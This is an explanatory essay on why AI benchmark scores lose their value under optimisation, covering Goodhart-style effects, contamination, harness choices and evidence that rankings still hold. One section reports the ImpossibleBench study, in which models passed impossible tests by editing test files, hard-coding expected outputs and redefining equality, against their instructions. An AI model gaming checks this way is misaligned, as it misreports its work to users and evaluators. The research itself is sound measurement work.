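# Why AI benchmark scores stop measuring progress once models are optimised for them, and who decides what counts as good

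## What a benchmark score is and how it becomes a target

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights. In AI the reference point is a score, usually a percentage. AI companies print these scores in their launch announcements, customers and investors read them, and the European Union's AI Act relies on them in several places. Unlike a surveyor's groove, a benchmark score can move, because the companies whose models are tested can work on raising it. People disagree about whether the score still measures anything once companies have done this, and about who should choose the next test.

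### One coding task and one exam question

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems written to test Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. One problem is to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the right answer is 12, because programmers count positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. A program that counts from one returns 1 and fails.

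A computer grades the model's program by running it through several unit tests, each of which feeds in an input and compares the output with the correct one. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program must pass all of them to get any credit. The benchmark score is the average over the 164 problems. Codex scored 28.8%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, scored zero.

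Even a rule this mechanical contains a choice, which is how many attempts the model gets. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of }\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs, drawn at random from the 200, all fail. With one attempt the formula reduces to c/n. Codex solved the odd-numbers problem about 17% of the time, or 34 times in 200, so the problem adds 0.17 to the total when k is 1 and about 0.85 when k is 10. Allowing 100 attempts per problem instead of one raised Codex's score on the whole test from 28.8% to 70.2%. The number of attempts is part of what evaluators call the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a model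 on a benchmark.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One high-school mathematics question is how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the choices. The answer is 76, though simply subtracting gives 75. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the grader takes the most likely letter as its answer. Guessing earns 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. GPT-3's scores on individual subjects ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

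A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their results, such as average scores, on one or more benchmarks. In 2024, The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* reported that the industry was watching the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers call the best score so far the "state of the art".

### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

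Training data is the material a model learns from. The Markup explains that benchmark makers traditionally divide their questions into three sets. The model learns from the training set, its developers adjust their settings using the validation set, and the test set provides a fresh check at the end. Only new questions can show whether the model has learned to answer others of the same kind, because it may have memorised those it has already seen.

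Test questions are hard to keep out of the training data of large language models, because these models learn from much of the public web. Codex trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from one programming-contest site. They then put HumanEval online with its answers, where the developers of any later model could find it. MMLU is public too. In the strict sense, a held-out test set consists of questions that the developers of the tested models never get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently uses this approach in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which runs volunteers' models on unseen data inside a closed environment (NIST, 2026).

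Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in the model's training data, or that the model can look them up during the test. Held-out questions guard against this. Saturation means that the best models score so close together near the top of the scale that the test can no longer distinguish them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its name suggests or its users claim it measures. The Markup gives the bar exam as an example of weak construct validity. OpenAI advertised that GPT-4 had passed it, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

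People often confuse contamination, saturation and a poorly chosen task, though each can occur without the others. Models can saturate a secret test by becoming good at it. They can train on the answers to a very hard test and still do badly. A test can also be secret and hard but irrelevant to the user's needs, as a bar exam would be for someone choosing a legal assistant. Fresh questions of the same kind deal with contamination and harder ones deal with saturation, but neither helps if the task was wrong to begin with.

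Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models had reached near-human scores on earlier language tests, and take this to suggest that the tests were missing important parts of language understanding. High scores alone cannot show that, since the models might have learned the language. The inference also depends on their observation that the same models were still well below people at language as a whole.

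### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Critics of benchmarks often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", though most of them credit it to the British economist Charles Goodhart. It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, places the sentence on page 308 and relates it to examination results. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and had called this "Goodhart's law".

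Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, as Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks wanted a number they could control as a means of controlling inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper as the first to mention the law. He writes that he meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on only limited observation.

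The two versions differ slightly. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities that tends to break down. For a benchmark, this would be the relationship between score and ability that people observed before anyone trained for the test. Strathern's version omits "tend", so taken literally it means that every target is a bad measure. It also leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities like to show that a target they have set is being met, so they may be lenient with those they catch manipulating it.

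The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a harsher conclusion at about the same time. His 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011), set out what people now call Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Goodhart's case, central bankers lost a useful statistic, but Campbell thought that the schools and police forces being measured would also get worse.

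Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and earned fees based on the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and argued in their defence that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. Campbell reports that most people found this scandalous, but that opinion was still divided on whether contractors could coach pupils on similar items from other tests. Both practices occur in AI. Training on the benchmark's own answers is called contamination, while training on thousands of similar exercises breaks no rule and may teach the underlying skill, how to do well on the test, or some of each. Campbell still thought that tests could be valuable indicators of achievement as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

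### From ImageNet to SWE-bench Verified

The field has changed its headline test several times. New image-recognition systems made their reputations in the 2010s on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that stayed in use for more than a decade. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before the top models passed the human score, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted about as long. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that MMLU would be an "enduring and informative goalpost". A little over three years later, Google's chief executive announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0% on it, just above the score Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. For code, *SWE-bench* (2023) replaced HumanEval. It gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 Python projects, and the model has to edit the project's code until its tests pass. The best model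 at the time solved 1.96% of the 2,294 problems. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that some problems had vague descriptions or tests that were too specific, so OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI said that this version was no longer useful either.

A good deal of money and some law now depend on benchmark scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They argue that these announcements, more than peer-reviewed papers, now define the state of the art. The Markup found that companies also meant the scores to impress investors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces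 draft guidance from January 2026, lists procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, and to help decide which general-purpose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

### The argument in four premises

The case that optimisation ruins benchmarks, and that the ruin hands power to someone, can be set out like this:

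1. People cite a benchmark and attach rewards to its score, and this attracts optimisation.
2. Optimisation raises the score faster than it raises the ability.
3. The score then stops showing progress.
4. Whoever picks the replacement gains authority over what counts as good.

Few people dispute that rewards attract effort. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Popular benchmarks also stay popular because, as Narayanan told The Markup, people want to compare new models with older ones and so keep using the same tests.

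Most of the disagreement is over the claim about speed. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark, but only 15 points higher on fresh tasks of the same kind. The other 5 points are a test-specific gain, meaning one that does not carry over to other tasks. The score has risen faster than the ability, but three quarters of the improvement is real. A reader who sees only the benchmark would overestimate the progress but would be right that there was some. If every company's model had the same 5-point gain, the ranking would also be right. The score stops showing progress only if the test-specific gain is large or differs between models in ways that outsiders cannot see. This reasoning also assumes that the score measured the ability at the start, which someone who doubts the test's construct validity will not accept.

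The claim about authority could be true even if the previous two are false. A test that models have mastered legitimately needs replacing as much as one they have gamed, and somebody has to choose the replacement.

### Six decisions

"Authority over evaluation" is shorthand for the power to make six decisions.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Hendrycks and colleagues settled on 57 subjects, and students gathered the questions from free online sources |
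| Defining a correct answer | MMLU's moral questions go by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020" |
| Grading | HumanEval uses unit tests; Chatbot Arena, a site that shows users answers from two anonymous models, uses their votes |
| Granting access to the questions | OpenAI put HumanEval online; NIST keeps its test data closed |
| Publishing results | Companies select the scores that go into a launch announcement |
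| Retiring the test | Researchers brought out SuperGLUE in 2019 to replace GLUE |

One party can hold most of these at once. For HumanEval, OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems, fixed the answers, supplied the grading software and published their own model's score. But they also released the questions, which let others check the grading. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct? (2023)* added stricter tests to the same 164 problems, and almost every score fell, by up to 23.1% where a model had one attempt, because the new tests rejected some programs that the original tests had accepted. A closed test like NIST's is better protected against contamination, but outsiders cannot find mistakes in an answer key they are not allowed to see.

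## The view that optimising for a score destroys it as a measure

Many people who work with AI benchmarks take Strathern's sentence more or less literally. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn policymakers that current benchmarks "degrade quickly" through contamination, saturation and optimisation pressure. (Their report comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and language models drafted most of it under the researchers' direction.) Supporters of Strathern's sentence have to explain how a score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, and they can point to several mechanisms.

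### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. With a benchmark, the goal is the ability and the proxy is the score. The paper distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

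In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the ability plus random error, so the highest score tends to include a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a town is probably not its best player. A company does something similar when it trains five versions of a model and launches the one with the best benchmark score. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this variant, because no proxy is exact.

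Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit. A benchmark has a similar limit if its answer key contains mistakes. Suppose 4 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong. A model that climbs from 50 to 90 has probably learned something, but one that scores 99 has reproduced at least three of the mistakes, most likely because it memorised the key.

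In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Marks on two different tests were correlated partly because of those skills, and after the drilling one mark predicts the other less well. Drilling a model in MMLU's four-option format could likewise raise its score without teaching it any law or chemistry.

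Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, along with the possibly untrue story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A customer reading a launch announcement wants to find the best model, but the company wants to sell its own and knows which scores the customer will look at.

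### A score made of ability and test-specific gain

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a model's score is its ability A plus a test-specific gain G, both in percentage points, and that the two vary independently from one model to the next. The correlation between score and ability is then

$$\text{corr}(A+G,\,A)=\frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_G^2}}$$

where σA is the standard deviation of ability among the models under comparison (roughly, how far a typical model lies from the average) and σG is the standard deviation of the gains. At a correlation of 1 the score ranks the models perfectly, and at 0 it is useless for ranking them. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last two columns also assume that ability and gain follow normal, bell-shaped distributions.

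| σA | σG | Correlation of score with ability | Chance that the higher scorer of two models is the abler one | Average lead in ability behind a 10-point lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.97 | 92% | 9.4 points |
| 12 | 6 | 0.89 | 85% | 8 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 75% | 5 points |
| 3 | 6 | 0.45 | 65% | 2 points |

A new benchmark resembles the top row, since models differ widely in ability and few companies have tuned for the test. As it becomes well known, the leading companies catch up with each other, which shrinks σA. They also tune harder and with uneven success, which increases σG. Either change alone lowers the correlation moderately, but together they lower it from 0.97 to 0.45. A 10-point lead in score then corresponds to a 2-point lead in ability on average. The test may still separate a leading model from a poor one, because ability varies much more across all models,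 but it is a poor guide for a customer choosing among the top few.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can discount the score to match. In the bottom row, that means dividing every lead by five. But outsiders seldom know how hard each company has tuned. The assumption that tuning is independent of model quality may also be wrong. The correlation in the bottom row would be below 0.45 if the companies with the weaker models tune hardest, and higher if the best laboratories are also the best at tuning.

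### The best of many attempts

Chance alone can produce a test-specific gain. Suppose a company builds 10 equally able variants of a model, and each variant's score contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 10 such errors is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant's score is about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, the number Meta tried privately on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4, the excess is about 20 points.

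These numbers are illustrative too, and an error of 10 points would be typical of a quiz with only 25 questions. Luck inflates the best score less on a longer test. If every variant had an even chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard deviation of their scores would be 3.9 points, and the best of 10 scores would be about 6 points too high. On SWE-bench, which has 2,294 problems, the best would be about 1.6 points too high.

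A company can benefit in the same way without launching ten variants. Developers make many small choices, such as when to stop training or how to word the instructions. Each time they make one by checking scores on the same test, they keep the best of several draws.

### Training questions written to order

Companies can pay for larger gains than luck would give them. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes what they buy from data suppliers for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good grade. Each item combines a task, a software environment to do it in and a verifier that grades the result. In a simple item, the model enters invoices into an expenses system, and the verifier checks the amounts and dates. Suppliers can charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for an item that includes a real user's actions,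 and around 10,000 yuan for one that records a whole piece of office work.

Some of the suppliers also write benchmarks. Mercor, an American company, advertises benchmarks and training datasets side by side in *Frontier data for frontier AI*, and lists the top five AI laboratories among its customers. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed insiders, describes a cruder version of the business in China and compares it to a cram school for olympiad contestants. A data company publishes a benchmark that almost every leading model fails, then sells the worried developers "sprint packs" of training questions from the same source. According to Huxiu, some suppliers keep scores low unfairly, by writing vague questions, using verifiers that reject correct solutions, or combining unrelated tasks into one. It quotes a blog by the researcher Jinyan Su, who says that benchmark makers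 want low scores because otherwise nobody would buy their data.

TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* repeats reports that AI companies pay experts large sums to write training examples for particular tests, including the notoriously hard Humanity's Last Exam. Companies can train for tests without intending to deceive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that researchers want great scores at launch, so they ask which training would help with the tested tasks. He thought this happened inadvertently. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, he said, this could explain much of the gap between their test results and their usefulness.

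In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues tested whether training on questions that resemble a benchmark's teaches models the subject or only the test. They trained some models on the benchmark's own questions and others on artificial lookalikes. They then measured how much this training widened the gap between each model's benchmark score and its accuracy on separate questions requiring the same capability. The lookalikes could inflate the score as much as the real questions did. The researchers also rewrote GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, changing the stories but keeping the steps of each solution. Models trained on the lookalikes did substantially worse on the rewritten problems.

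This is better evidence for the view than any leaked answer key, because nobody broke a rule. The usual checks for contamination search the training data for copied or nearly copied test questions, and here there were none. Yet part of the improvement did not carry over to the same sums in different words. Thankaraj and colleagues also audited 46 models with downloadable parameters and found similar patterns. The controlled experiments show that lookalike data can have this effect, but its size in the closed models that most customers use remains unknown.

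### Harnesses and selective reporting

A company can raise a score without changing the model. The opportunities are greatest on agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a browser, because the harness (the software that runs the model) determines how long the model may work, what it can see and whether it may try again. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the announcements that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made in one week of September 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for its Opus 5 model, while Meta reported 68.3% for the same model. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%.

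That second difference is 23 points, while the four companies' new models were all within 8 points of each other on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that all four announcements included. Differences in set-up could therefore easily decide such a ranking. Marie complains that a company may search for the best settings for its new model and then compare the result with older or borrowed scores for its rivals. Simple cheating doesn't explain the AutomationBench numbers, though, because Meta's result for its competitor was almost double the competitor's own. The companies may have used different versions of the test, or different tools and time limits.

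Choosing which results to publish has much the same effect as choosing among variants. If a company runs 20 benchmarks on a model that is exactly as good as its rival's, luck will put it ahead on about 10, and it can publish only those. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks they counted in the 2025 announcements appeared in only one company's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Cherry-picking would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary specialisation, because a company launching a speech model needs tests that makers of text models don't need.

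Companies also have little to lose. Reiter (2025) points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that their valuations go up when they report good scores and do not go down when "obscure academics" question the scores.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

On some benchmarks, the model itself can find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by making tests that no correct program can pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming problems, and changed the unit tests to contradict the written task. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers within a range. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. In a second version of each benchmark, they kept the correct tests and added contradictory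 ones, so the same function call had to return two different results.

The instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. A model that obeyed them would score zero, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer.

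Zhong and colleagues found four methods in the transcripts. Some models edited the test file. Others wrote programs that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how many times the test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. The most elaborate method was to redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

How often models cheated depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, changing the wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, letting the model hand a faulty task back to a human cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on ordinary, solvable tasks.

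Zhong and colleagues showed that leading models of 2025 would often exploit a grader they could access when correct work could not earn a pass. Their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the models could read and edit the tests, which the original benchmarks do not allow. GPT-5's 76% cheating rate under these conditions therefore does not mean that 76% of its ordinary SWE-bench passes were fake. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so cheating does not have to increase with ability.

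A model with internet access can simply look up the answers. Reiter cites an experiment by Han and colleagues in which some models' performance on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, where some of the test data was stored.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In most of these examples, ability could still be improving along with the score, only more slowly. Strathern's sentence suggests that the outcome can be worse, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. AI companies use a reward model's score in place of human judgement when they train a chatbot, so the chatbot is optimised for that score.

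Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They generated 100,000 comparisons in which this model picked the better of two answers, and used most of them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and tracked the gold score. For the optimisation they used both best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

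Both scores rose at first. After a certain point the proxy score continued to rise while the gold score fell. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical distance). The constant α reflects how much quality improves early on, and β how strongly further optimisation undoes the improvement. Each method has its own α and β. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

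Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. More training comparisons also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller one's.

Random error cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if true quality is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent error that is either normal or small and bounded, expected quality always rises with the proxy score, or very nearly so. The table above shows this situation, and even its worst row has a positive correlation. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered the models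 of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy, but three years later models in ImpossibleBench were redefining "equals" to pass tests.

Later researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports it across a wide range of simulated environments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends it to methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as a stand-in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

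The result shows that optimising for a decent proxy need not do any good. But the original experiment used a reward model rather than a benchmark, and its gold standard was also a model. The experiment does not establish that companies have optimised for any particular benchmark past the point where real quality starts to fall.

### How large the gains can get and what they cost

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains what separates mild cases from severe ones, modelling the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is very slight. If huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than equally huge differences in the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

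Unearned gains in a percentage score are limited, but some are much larger than others. A benchmark can remain useful despite a good deal of memorisation, but almost any tampering with its tests makes it useless. If a tenth of the questions have leaked, memorising them adds about 4 points to the score of a model that can really solve 60% of the tasks, because it could already solve most of the leaked ones. Redefining "equals" so that every test passes adds 40 points. It would add 80 points for a model that can solve only 20% of the tasks, and this much worse model would then beat any competitor that did the work properly.

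The view also assumes that there is an easier way to raise the score than gaining the ability, which isn't always true. For example, a test could ask a model to multiply, without a calculator, two seven-digit numbers drawn at random on the day. There are about 80 trillion such pairs, far too many to memorise, so the practical way to do well is to learn to multiply. The score would remain a good measure of multiplication however hard companies optimised for it. Hiding the unit tests in ImpossibleBench worked for a related reason, since it left the models with no test to edit or imitate.

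Shortcuts also become more attractive as scores rise. When the best model solves 20% of the tasks, developers can probably still make many ordinary improvements that will help with other work too. At 90%, the remaining tasks are the hardest ones and those with faulty answer keys. Gaining another point by improving the model's ability now takes much more effort, while a shortcut takes about as much as before. A company under pressure to announce a record has the most reason to take the shortcut at this stage, when the leading models are also closest together and a few points can change their order.

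Bought training data could improve a model's real ability or only its test score. A pack of questions modelled on one test may teach little beyond that test, but model trainers interviewed by Huxiu said that 10,000 to 100,000 sufficiently good items could make a model quite competent in a specialised field. An expert who wrote linguistics tasks for OpenAI told The Information that he could think of three or four tasks a week that the o3 model could not do, but only one or two a week for GPT-5. This hints at real learning, because he had to invent new tasks each time, which makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation. However, he is only one person and had been helping to train the models himself.

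## The view that benchmarks still track progress

People who defend benchmarks mostly accept that the scores are inflated. They argue that a better model still usually scores higher than a worse one, and that when scores rise over the years, the models really have improved. This can be true even if some models' scores are inflated more than others'. If model X would score 10 points higher than model Y without inflation, Y outscores X only if its inflation exceeds X's by more than 10 points. The most direct way to find out whether inflation differs that much is to rebuild the test with new questions and give it to the same models.

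### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with new photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost a decade, often adjusting their models based on scores from the test images themselves.

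The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could. For ImageNet, it took photographs from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. It then paid online workers to look at grids of 48 candidates and pick the ones that showed the right object. For CIFAR-10, it went back to the larger collection its makers had used, and two graduate students did the work of the original student labellers. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

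Every model did worse on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%, and Recht and colleagues equate the loss on ImageNet with about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the top model slipped to third and the fourth moved up to first, while AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in 2012, was 64th on both tests. Straight lines described the relationship between old and new accuracy well:

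$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

A model with 90% on the old CIFAR-10 would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%, so the lead grows from 5 points to more than 8. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the lead should have shrunk on new images, because the later models had been through more tuning. Some of the widening may be arithmetic, since scores bunched near 100% spread out when a test gets harder, but there was no sign of the shrinkage that tuning would cause.

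Bad luck in the choice of images would account for only about a point of the accuracy drop on a test of 10,000. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they tested this by making three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. In the version described above, an average of 73% of the workers who saw each image had picked it, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When the average was 85%, the drop was 3.2 points, and when it was 93%, models scored 2.1 points higher. How obvious the photographs are can therefore change accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst networks when AlexNet and its close relatives are excluded.

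Tuning might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. To check for this, researchers need a second test drawn from the same data as the first.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, lets entrants submit many times and follow their position on a public ranking, which uses one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, which entrants have not been able to tune for. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared results on the two parts across 120 competitions. Entrants who had overfitted to the public part, meaning they had adapted their models to its quirks, should have done worse on the final one. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

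These results predate large language models. The image models learned from a fixed set of training photographs, and Kaggle's entrants could not see the test answers. A large language model's training data covers much of the public web and may include both the test questions and the answers.

### Moritz Hardt on why benchmarks worked

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has built a general account of benchmarks on findings like these, in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) and an essay of the same title for the institute. He accepts nearly all the criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test set private, but they put it on the internet and ran millions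 of evaluations on it. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed by that theory, yet ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade.

Hardt's explanation starts from the finding that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but that the ranking of models can be reproduced. The ranking on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the ranking on ImageNet, which agrees with rankings on many other datasets. To test this further, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores matter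 much less.

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that even when labellers are unreliable, it is better to collect one label per item than to collect several and take the majority answer. The same budget then pays for more items, which makes it easier to tell the models apart.

It is less clear why heavy reuse did so little damage. Recht and colleagues offered two explanations. Researchers may have noticed a new model only when it clearly beat the record, so they learned little about the test's quirks from their other attempts. Or the models may have been too alike, since everyone used similar training methods on the same photographs, and those methods may not be able to produce a network that does well on the test images but badly on others like them. The data did not favour either explanation. The second gives some reason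 to worry about language models, because their developers all choose their own training data.

Many people also want more from a benchmark than a ranking. A hospital choosing software to read scans needs to know whether the best system is good enough, and the best of twenty may not be. A regulator with a fixed threshold needs to know whether a system meets it.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable. In his essay, he traces the current problems to language models. Because these models train on the web, nobody outside the company that built one knows how much its training prepared it for a given test, and a worse model may score higher because it had more of that preparation. Language models also do many different tasks, so evaluators combine the results of many tests into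 one ranking, which can depend on models that have no chance of coming first.

Adding weak models to a leaderboard can change which of two stronger models has the better average rank, as an invented example shows. Model A beats model B on the first of three tests, and B beats A on the other two. If they are the only entrants, B has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Two weak models then enter, finishing between A and B on the first test and behind both on the others. B's rank on the first test falls from second to fourth, so its average becomes 2 and A takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

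Hardt's last worry is that models will become better than the people who grade them. Evaluators can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a few human grades. But when the model being tested is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

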